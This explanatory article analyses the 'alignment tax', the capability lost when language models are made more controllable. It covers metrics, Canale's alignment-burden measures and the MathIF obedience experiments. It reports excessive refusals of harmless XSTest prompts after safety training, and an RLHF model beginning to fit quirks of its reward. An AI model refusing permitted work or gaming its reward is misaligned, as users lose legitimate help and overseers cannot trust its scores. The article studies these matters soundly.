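# The capability cost of controllability across language model generations

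## Controllability, capability and the alignment tax

Developers and users judge a language model partly by what it can do, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing working code, and partly by how well they can direct it, such as whether it answers in the requested language, keeps to a set length or declines to help with a crime. Changes that make a model easier to direct sometimes lower its scores on difficult tasks. This loss is the capability cost of controllability. Researchers have measured it since at least 2021, but they know much less about how it changes from one model generation to the next.

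### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes models pretrained on 400 billion tokens, most of them from filtered web pages and books. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, which is different from answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped.

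Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result without human judgement.

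A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually between special markers that separate it from the answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Some developers fine-tune a model on long chains of thought from a stronger model, some use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and many do one and then the other.

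### Controllability and obedience

Controllability is how reliably a model does what its user or developer specifies. They may specify the format, length or language of an answer, whether the model uses a chain of thought, or limits on content.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics problems, some of which include the instruction "In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas." Suppose a user adds this instruction to a question about how much money a theatre took in by selling 1250 tickets at 12 dollars each. A model that answers "15,000 dollars" has done the arithmetic correctly but broken the instruction, while "15000 dollars" is correct and follows it. "1500 dollars" follows the instruction but is wrong, and "1,500 dollars" is wrong and breaks the instruction.

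Fu and colleagues score the comma rule and the arithmetic separately, since a few lines of code can detect a comma and a comparison with the known answer can check the arithmetic. Such tests measure one part of controllability, obedience, which here means the share of explicit instructions a model satisfies, not its attitude. Avoiding commas is more awkward on harder problems, where coordinates, lists of cases and ordinary subordinate clauses all use them. A model that obeys has to write mathematics differently from most of its training data, and this alone could plausibly cause some mistakes.

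Obeying a user can also conflict with limits that a developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, their fine-tuned version of GPT-3, produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained some models only for helpfulness and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Testers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the helpfulness-only models. A claim that one model is more controllable than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who gives the instruction and what the instruction governs.

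### Interventions at the prompt, in decoding and in training

A controllability intervention is any change that someone makes in order to raise controllability.

The easiest way to turn a language model into an assistant is to prompt it. Askell and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and put a 4,600-word prompt before each query, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.

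Decoding is the token-by-token generation of the output, and software can intervene partway through. Fu and colleagues let a reasoning model finish its chain of thought, appended the word "Wait", and then repeated the user's constraint just before the answer. A blunter method is to block forbidden tokens. Blocking every token that contains a comma guarantees compliance with the no-commas rule, regardless of the effect on the arithmetic.

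Training interventions change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are large interventions, but a developer can also make a small adjustment to the reward. In some reinforcement learning runs, Fu and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when the model used the special markers around its reasoning. In other runs, they gave no reward to answers that exceeded a maximum length.

Whether an intervention happens during training or at inference affects what a tester can learn about capability loss. A tester can run the same weights with and without a prompt or decoding rule. Training changes the weights, so the tester has to compare two different models, and the loss may appear even on tasks that include no instruction.

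Some methods cross the boundary. Askell and colleagues also tried context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as the original behaves with it. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. On many of their evaluations the distilled model performed about as well as the prompted one, though the contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53 per cent of the time.

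### The alignment tax

Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues define alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, including unstated ones. Under either definition, alignment covers more than following instructions about format, but the two overlap heavily. Most early measurements of the capability lost to controllability appeared under the name "alignment tax".

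The idea of an alignment tax predates attempts to measure it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the cost in terms of time. His page, preserved on the Alignment Forum as *Aligning adds time*, proposes that a careful project would need at least 50 per cent longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained the term as extra technical cost for safety.

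Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax by running the same benchmarks with and without their prompt. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the drops they saw on several public benchmarks after RLHF, and they could reverse most of these drops by changing the training procedure. The term stayed informal for years. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) found no mathematical definition in earlier work and proposed one.

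In informal use, "alignment tax" also covered several different costs. Jan Leike, who co-led the team behind InstructGPT, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, Leike guessed that this was 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment causes, which was about nine months for OpenAI's first pipeline of this kind and about three once the code and data existed. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts developer time and computing as well as lost performance, and gives "safety tax" as a synonym. The capability cost of controllability corresponds only to the performance tax, and "safety tax" is most useful as the name for the part of it that safety training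 causes.

A performance tax can be negative. Askell and colleagues used the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" in 2021 because their prompt lowered the coding scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. Bai and colleagues later reported "alignment bonuses" from RLHF in their larger models. The LessWrong entry treats zero tax as the best case, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* specifically disputes.

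A bonus may arise partly because a benchmark question is itself an instruction, and a pretrained model that has the relevant knowledge can still lose the mark by continuing the text instead of answering. The results of Bai and colleagues fit this explanation. Their larger models gained on zero-shot tests, which include no worked examples, but only held level on few-shot tests, where examples in the prompt already show the pretrained model what form an answer should take. If this explanation is right, some of the bonus comes from better use of abilities the model already had, and a benchmark score cannot distinguish this from an increase in the abilities themselves.

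### Size, checkpoint and generation

A single measurement shows how much capability one model loses from one intervention, so a claim about a trend needs several measurements. The result also depends on which models the researcher compares.

Developers often train the same design at several sizes. Askell and colleagues had seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights), all pretrained on the same amount of text from the same sources. Comparing the alignment tax across these models shows how it changes with parameter count when the rest of the training setup stays fixed.

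A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training. A model's behaviour can change a good deal between checkpoints of the same run. Bai and colleagues, for example, scored a model during RLHF with two separate preference models, only one of which supplied its reward. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign that the model had begun to fit the quirks of its reward. The alignment tax may therefore differ before and after that point, even though no new model has been released.

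A model generation is a successive release in one developer's line, as when Alibaba followed Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. A new generation can change the pretraining data, the architecture, the fine-tuning examples, the rewards, and whether the model writes a chain of thought by default, all at once. Only comparing generations shows whether the cost is falling as developers release new models, but this comparison is also the hardest to interpret because any of those differences could change the cost. A reasoning model that one company makes by further training another company's weights, as DeepSeek did with Meta's Llama, does not count as a new generation of either line.

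These comparisons are easy to mix up because "scale" can refer to any of them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) summarises the early experiments as showing that the tax shrinks with scale within the families studied, where "scale" means model size. Applying this result to next year's models assumes that they will differ from this year's mainly in being larger, when they may be smaller, train for longer and go through a different kind of safety training. Canale's own experiments compare Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and repeat part of the work on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion. Comparing generations would mean applying the same intervention to models of the same size from both series, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

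Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This warning applies even more strongly across model generations, which differ in more than size.

### Why the direction matters

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned but more capable model, and they thought developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Leike argues that if several companies have equally good pretrained models and one accepts a performance tax on some capability, customers who care about that capability can move to a competitor. Leike thought even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in such a market, unless someone enforces a common standard. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion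 and Midjourney and was used less, though the products also differed in other ways.

One reply is that a developer need not incur the tax on every action. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that making the 0.1 per cent of actions that could be catastrophic a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of the whole system. This works for expensive checks that a developer can switch on selectively, but it helps less with a training intervention, which changes the weights used for every answer.

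So far this section has considered the capability cost at one time, but how long developers are under pressure to skip an intervention depends on whether that cost rises or falls across model generations. Suppose an intervention lowers a reasoning benchmark score by five points today, and the loss halves with each new generation. After three generations the loss is about 0.6 points, and a developer has little to gain by leaving the intervention out. If another intervention lowers the score by one point today and the loss doubles each time, the loss reaches eight points after three generations, and the temptation to skip it grows with every release. A test on today's models alone would favor the second intervention, even though its capability cost becomes much larger.

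Leike raises a similar worry about using AI systems to do alignment research, and measures the tax in extra computing. Suppose the research needed for each new generation would cost 1 per cent of that generation's development budget if the AI system doing it carried no tax. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise the cost to 11 per cent, which a company could afford. Leike adds the condition that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation. At 10,000 per cent, the research would cost slightly more than developing the new system.

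## How the capability cost is measured

Most studies measure the capability cost by scoring a model on a benchmark with and without the intervention and reporting the difference. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) formally defines the alignment tax this way, as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. A negative value therefore means that the score rose. Comparing these differences across generations is harder, because a newer model usually starts from a higher score and often follows instructions better even before the intervention.

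### Four ways to express a loss

Let s₀ be the share of questions a model answers correctly without the intervention, and s₁ the share with it. Four common measures of the loss are:

absolute loss = s₀ − s₁

relative loss = (s₀ − s₁) / s₀

growth in the error rate = (s₀ − s₁) / (1 − s₀)

change in log-odds = ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))

Absolute loss is the drop in the model's accuracy, in percentage points. Relative loss divides that drop by the original accuracy, and growth in the error rate divides it by the original error rate. The last formula measures the fall in the logarithm of the odds, which are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

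Some measures of capability cost ignore gains. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or as zero if performance doesn't drop. This makes little difference to a single large loss, but it can distort an average. If an intervention lowers the score by two points on one benchmark and raises it by two on another, the average signed cost is zero, but the average tax under this rule is one point. Random variation between runs would create an apparent tax in the same way.

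### The same four points in two generations

Suppose that making an older model more obedient lowers its benchmark score from 70 to 66 per cent, and that the same intervention lowers a newer model's score on the same benchmark from 95 to 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but differences of this kind are common.

| Measure | Older model, 70 to 66 | Newer model, 95 to 91 | Change in the cost |
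|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 4 points | 4 points | None |
| Relative loss | 5.7% | 4.2% | Fell |
| Growth in the error rate | 13% | 80% | Rose |
| Change in log-odds | 0.18 | 0.63 | Rose |

Depending on the metric, the developer could truthfully report from the same scores that the cost stayed the same, fell by a quarter, or more than tripled.

Each measure suits a different purpose. A company that sends either model a thousand such questions gets 40 more wrong answers after the intervention. But if its staff have to find and repair every mistake, the number of repairs rises from 300 to 340 with the older model and from 50 to 90 with the newer one.

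The argument for log-odds comes from models of how benchmark scores depend on ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the following relation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Near the top of the curve, a large change in capability changes the score only slightly. The log-odds of the score equal α_b (C_m − D_b), so on any one benchmark a change in log-odds is proportional to a change in capability. By this measure, the newer model in the example lost 3.4 times as much capability as the older one. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the most capable models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark where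 α_b is 1, the older model's loss would equal about four months of that progress and the newer model's about fourteen.

These figures assume that a single number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. An intervention that reduces a model's mathematical ability but not its coding ability would also break the assumption.

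Log-odds are also sensitive to errors in the benchmark. If 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97, and the calculation should use the distance from 97 instead of 100. With that correction, the newer model's loss rises from 0.63 to 1.14, while the older model's rises only from 0.18 to 0.20. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) proposes estimating ability from the difficulty of the individual questions a model gets right, which separates strong models better than plain accuracy does.

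Other sciences have the same problem. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology: equal changes in the strength of people's memories produce unequal changes in how much they recall, so whether one group forgot faster than another depends on an assumption about how strength turns into recall. In epidemiology, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a treatment and a patient's group both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups in absolute terms, relative terms or both. The same holds when an intervention and a model generation both affect a score. A researcher who tries several metrics is therefore certain to find one on which the cost changed.

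Some comparisons give the same result on all four measures. If the older model falls from 70 to 66 and the newer one from 72 to 64, the newer model loses more on every measure, because it starts higher and ends lower. Two generations also differ on every measure if one loses capability and the next gains it. In other cases, a study should at least publish both scores for each model so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

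### Comparing costs at the same level of obedience

The example so far leaves out what the developer got for the four points. The exchange rate includes it:

exchange rate = (s₀ − s₁) / (c₁ − c₀)

where c₀ and c₁ are the obedience or safety scores before and after the intervention. Suppose the older model's obedience rose from 50 to 70 per cent and the newer model's from 80 to 90. The older model lost 0.2 points of capability for each point of obedience, and the newer one lost 0.4. *SAHOO* (2026), which concerns AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, uses a similar ratio in the opposite direction, dividing the capability gained by the alignment lost.

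An exchange rate is an average, and the first gains in obedience often reduce capability the least. Suppose the developer applies the intervention to the older model at several strengths, and its benchmark score is 69 when obedience reaches 60 per cent, 66 at 70 per cent and 58 at 80 per cent. The first ten-point gain in obedience lowers the score by one point, the second by three and the third by eight. Two studies of this model could report very different exchange rates only because they stopped at different strengths. A real experiment shows the same pattern. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, the dataset that improved safety more also reduced capability more. Comparing only the capability losses would make the less effective dataset look better.

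A better method is therefore to choose an obedience target and compare how much capability each model loses in reaching it. At a target of 80 per cent, the older model in the example loses 12 points and the newer one loses nothing, because it starts there. At 90 per cent, the newer model loses four points and the older one may be unable to reach the target. Because the comparison depends on the target, reporting several is more informative than reporting one.

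A measured capability cost of zero can be misleading, because the newer model's initial obedience came from earlier training that may itself have reduced capability. The result also depends on whether the target is fixed or relative to each model's starting point. Canale first measured the training needed to reduce false answers to a fixed rate, then the training needed to halve each model's initial rate. With the second target, much of the larger models' advantage disappeared.

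Plotting capability against obedience for every version of a model shows the cost at all targets at once. Some versions will be worse than another version on one axis and no better on the other, and the researcher can discard these. The rest trace the Pareto frontier, along which neither capability nor obedience can rise without the other falling. The cost of reaching a target c* is then:

cost(c*) = s₀ − (the highest score among versions with obedience of at least c*)

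Young reads the frontier the other way, fixing the change in capability and finding the largest possible gain in safety.

A developer usually releases only one version of a model, and this version may lie below the frontier, in which case its score has dropped by more than its obedience requires. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested intermediate versions by blending the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before instruction tuning and 29.1 per cent afterwards. A blend with 70 per cent of the weight on the tuned model scored 33.0 per cent, higher than either. The 2.4-point loss would be avoidable if the blend were as obedient as the tuned model. However, instruction-following improved as the tuned model's share grew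 in the Gemma-3 models for which Hu and colleagues plotted it, so a blend may gain accuracy partly by giving up obedience.

### Canale's three measures of alignment burden

Canale defines alignment burden as the amount of some resource needed to make a model meet a fixed safety target. The target consists of a test and a tolerated rate of violations, such as harmful answers to no more than 5 per cent of a set of requests. The definition also fixes the alignment method and the model's starting state, because a better method could reach the same target with less of the resource.

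Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden. The first is the number of distinct failures that testers find when they attack the model with a fixed procedure and budget. The second is the effort needed to reach the target, in training examples or computing. The third is the capability lost by the time the model reaches it, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. Weak attackers will find few failures in any model, a poor training recipe will inflate the effort, and a narrow set of tests will miss some of the lost capability. Canale therefore recommends using at least two measures and treating disagreements between them as informative.

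A model could meet a target for harmful answers by refusing every request, so Canale's full protocol also limits both refusals of harmless requests and loss of capability. As a result, a large loss of capability can appear as a failure to reach the target. In Canale's experiments on false answers and risky stated dispositions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost general knowledge during the correction and met its targets in only one of six runs.

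The number of failures and the number of training examples cannot fall below zero, but a capability cost can, as when RLHF raised the scores of the larger models that Bai and colleagues trained. This matters for Canale's method of finding trends, which fits the burden to a power law:

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of its capability, and α sets how fast the burden grows. Researchers usually fit such a law by drawing a straight line through logarithms, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Leaving out the models that gained would bias the trend towards losses, so Canale recommends modelling the capability cost as a signed quantity. Both of Canale's own studies measured only the effort to reach a target, so the exponents they report describe training effort and not lost capability.

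### Converting a loss into computing

A four-point drop on a mathematics test may represent a very different loss from a four-point drop on a general knowledge test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert changes in scores into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its score after some improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that would have produced the same score without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. Canale proposes the same kind of conversion for capability costs. When an intervention lowers the score, the ratio is below one.

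Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of one developer's models against their training compute, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to a new score. By this method, the training that turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 improved its GPQA score as much as using about nine times the pretraining compute would have.

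In the invented example, suppose that ten times as much training compute adds 1 to the log-odds on the benchmark, enough to raise a score from 50 to 73 per cent. After the intervention, the older model performs like one trained with 65 per cent of its compute, and the newer model performs like one trained with 23 per cent of its own.

The conversion needs a reliable curve for each family of models, and Epoch AI had too little data to fit one for Qwen, the family studied by Canale and by Hu and colleagues. The result may also not hold at other scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a change in training can alter the slope of the curve as well as shift it, and the value of that change in compute then depends on how much compute the developer uses. The result also varies by benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT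 was worth more than 3,900 times as much compute for following instructions, but nothing on many other language benchmarks.

Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when in use, to recover the lost score. If it matches the original only by writing two answers and submitting the better one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100 per cent. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post about the essay, includes a correction to 30 per cent, because the model uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the computing. This measure is easy to convert into money, but it requires a way to recognise the better answer, and it has no finite value if no number of attempts can recover the lost score.

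### Losses that accuracy scores miss

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off and recommends testing safety and usefulness together. Even a perfectly measured accuracy score leaves out several things users care about.

Accuracy scores alone can miss an increase in output length. A model may keep its accuracy after an intervention by writing more, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Output length can vary widely. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on. A tester can set the same token limit for the model with and without the intervention, so that extra length lowers accuracy, or report token counts beside the scores.

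Mathematics and coding benchmarks also reveal little about refusals of harmless requests, because they contain few questions that look dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes excessive refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training and measures it alongside compliance with harmful requests. A common test, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with versions given one of two kinds of safety training, STAR-1 or SafePATH. The original refused 1.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the STAR-1 and SafePATH versions refused 36.4 and 41.2 per cent respectively. The increase is large, although ordinary users would see far fewer refusals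 because the designers of such tests write prompts to look unsafe, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) explains.

Training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70 per cent confidence, about seventy are correct. Hu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B only from 43.6 to 43.1 per cent, but the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.45. Gemma-3-4B gained almost two points of accuracy while its gap grew from 0.02 to 0.64. Anyone who used either model's confidence to decide which answers to check would be much worse off after tuning, which the accuracy scores don't show.

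## Restoring obedience on one benchmark: the MathIF experiments

Calculating an exchange rate between obedience and capability requires scores for both from the same experiment. Fu and colleagues recorded both in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, using a benchmark they built called MathIF, and concluded that there is an "inherent trade-off" between reasoning and obedience. In their main experiment, three models became more obedient but less accurate, losing between 0.4 and 23 points of accuracy for each point of obedience gained. This wide range suggests that the exchange rate depends heavily on the model and the method.

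Fu and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in July 2026. The published abstract has the same conclusions in almost the same words. The figures below come from the preprint.

### How MathIF works

MathIF consists of 420 mathematics problems with instructions attached. Ninety come from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and ninety from each of three harder collections, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. The other sixty are all the problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition.

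The instructions draw on 15 constraints that a short program can check. Some limit the number of words. Others require or forbid certain keywords, set the language, or govern bullet points, capital letters and commas. The rest specify how the answer begins or ends, for example with a fixed closing phrase. A third of the prompts contain one constraint, a third two and a third three. Fu and colleagues sampled the combinations at random after removing incompatible ones by hand.

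For a prompt with n constraints, let Iᵢ be 1 if the answer satisfies constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. The two obedience scores are:

hard accuracy = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ

soft accuracy = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

An answer that satisfies two of three constraints scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy. Correctness is a separate score that depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key.

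Fu and colleagues tested 23 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The most obedient, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on 50.7 per cent of prompts. Larger models were not always more obedient. Qwen3-4B reached 44.1 per cent, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning traces. Most models were less obedient on harder problems. Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 73 per cent on GSM8K and 18 per cent on AIME.

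Obedience depends on which constraints a prompt combines, as well as how many. Qwen3-14B fully obeyed 41 per cent of the prompts with two constraints but 48 per cent of those with three, probably because some of the 30 pairs in the benchmark are harder than most of the 15 triples.

### The cost of adding constraints

Before trying to raise obedience, Fu and colleagues added the constraints to the problems and found that correctness fell in 21 of the 23 models. The Qwen3 models are the most useful to compare because they come from one developer and one release.

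| Qwen3 model | Hard accuracy | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.86 | 40.95 | 32.14 | 8.81 | 21.5% |
| 1.7B | 30.24 | 62.38 | 51.19 | 11.19 | 17.9% |
| 4B | 44.05 | 68.10 | 58.57 | 9.53 | 14.0% |
| 8B | 37.86 | 69.52 | 66.43 | 3.09 | 4.4% |
| 14B | 50.71 | 71.43 | 64.29 | 7.14 | 10.0% |
| 32B | 43.81 | 72.62 | 70.00 | 2.62 | 3.6% |

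The relative loss shrinks as model size increases, except that the 8B and 14B models are out of order. The pattern is weaker in points because the smallest model had fewer correct answers to begin with. The clearest comparison is between the 4B and 32B models, which have almost identical hard accuracy, yet the 4B model lost more than three times as many points. The 14B model was the most obedient, so part of its larger loss may come from the extra obedience.

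The heaviest losses were among the models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Their relative losses ranged from 19 per cent at 32 billion parameters to 40 per cent at 1.5 billion. Fu and colleagues suspect a limitation of supervised fine-tuning, because QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which were trained with reinforcement learning, lost only 3 to 4 per cent. But in the same results, s1-32B lost only 3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning alone, and DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview lost 38 per cent despite reinforcement learning.

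A model can also lose little accuracy because it mostly fails to follow the constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B answered slightly more problems correctly with constraints than without, but it followed every constraint in only 15.5 per cent of prompts. But a model that rarely follows them can still lose accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct followed every constraint in just 9 per cent of prompts, and it answered a fifth fewer problems correctly with constraints than without.

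### Repeating the constraint before the answer

Fu and colleagues suspected that reasoning models disobey because the chain of thought puts thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. They sorted each model's outputs into six groups by chain length and found that obedience fell as length rose. This is weak evidence, since hard problems produce long chains and also get less obedient answers. Their follow-up test is better because it held the problems fixed. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning about a GSM8K problem, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy declined steadily as they increased the number of extensions from two to eight.

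If distance is the trouble, moving the instruction closer should help. In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues did this by appending a single "Wait" and then the constraint at the end of the chain of thought. Since there are 420 prompts, the percentages convert into whole numbers of answers:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Correctness | More prompts obeyed | Fewer correct answers | Points lost per point gained |
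|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 → 21.66 | 31.67 → 22.38 | 19 | 39 | 2.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.57 → 14.53 | 51.90 → 30.00 | 4 | 92 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 → 59.29 | 70.00 → 63.81 | 65 | 26 | 0.4 |

Fu and colleagues describe the loss of correct answers as modest. That is fair for Qwen3-32B, which obeyed 65 more prompts and got 26 fewer answers right, but not for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which obeyed four more prompts and lost 42 per cent of its correct answers.

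Apart from the confidence intervals on these scores, the figure of 23 is also sensitive to small changes in the number of prompts obeyed. If the model had obeyed two more prompts instead of four more, the exchange rate would have been 46. The loss is hard to attribute to obedience, because the model barely became more obedient. The inserted text probably disrupted its reasoning in some other way.

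Qwen3-32B had the smallest loss in points, relative terms and log-odds. But its error rate grew by 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the DeepSeek model, which was already getting most of the problems wrong.

These losses come on top of those from adding the constraints. DeepSeek's 1.5B model answered 52.9 per cent of the problems correctly with no constraints, 31.7 per cent with them and 22.4 per cent when they appeared twice. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 72.6, 70.0 and 63.8 per cent. Most of the small model's loss therefore came from adding the constraints, while most of Qwen3-32B's came from repeating them. An exchange rate for the repetition alone leaves out the loss from adding the constraints.

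### Whether the word "Wait" caused the loss

The experiment both added an extra "Wait" and repeated the constraint. Fu and colleagues also tested "Wait" without the constraint in their test of longer reasoning, but they reported only soft accuracy for it, so their results don't show how much each change affected correctness.

*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) provides most of the missing comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by testing it with one forced "Wait" and no constraints. Accuracy fell from 66.4 to 64.3 per cent on GSM8K, rose from 77.2 to 78.6 per cent on MATH-500, and changed by less than a point on the two AIME exams. The same model lost 9.3 points on MathIF, so one "Wait" is unlikely to account for much of that loss.

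Appending "Wait" many times can lower accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes forcing three DeepSeek distilled models, including this one, to keep reasoning by appending "Wait" until they reached a minimum length. Accuracy did not rise steadily with length, and it declined at large token budgets. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which repeated prompts of this sort often lowered accuracy. At best, accuracy rose at first and then oscillated. Fu and colleagues used only one "Wait" in the main experiment, so these results are more relevant to their test of longer reasoning.

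Neither Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B nor Qwen3-32B has a comparable control, which would be most useful for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Even if "Wait" alone did not reduce correctness, another explanation would remain. A model that has just solved a problem may treat any interruption as a hint that its answer was wrong and change it. A fuller experiment would compare correctness after appending "Wait" and the constraint with correctness after appending "Wait" and a neutral sentence of the same length. If the neutral sentence reduced correctness as much, the loss would have little to do with obedience.

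### Rewarding the format and capping the length

Fu and colleagues also tried two interventions during training. For both, they measured obedience on MathIF, and they measured mathematical ability as the average score on five other sets of problems without constraints, so the exchange rates are only loosely comparable with those from repeating the constraint.

The MathIF experiments trained four Qwen2.5 base models, two of them specialised in mathematics, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning roughly doubled the 7B general model's mathematics score, from 13.6 to 28.4, but lowered its hard accuracy, the measure of obedience, from 16.0 to 10.5. With the format reward, a small bonus for marking off the reasoning, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 14.5 on hard accuracy. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics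 and 4.0 points higher on hard accuracy, a loss of 0.9 points in mathematics for each point of hard accuracy gained. Compared with the base model, it scored about 11 points higher in mathematics and only about 1.5 points lower on hard accuracy.

The same reward produced a worse trade-off in the 1.5B general model, which lost 3.4 points in mathematics and gained 1.4 in obedience, or about 2.4 points lost for each point gained. The specialised models' obedience did not meaningfully improve. The format reward slightly lowered both scores in the 1.5B model and left both almost unchanged in the 7B model.

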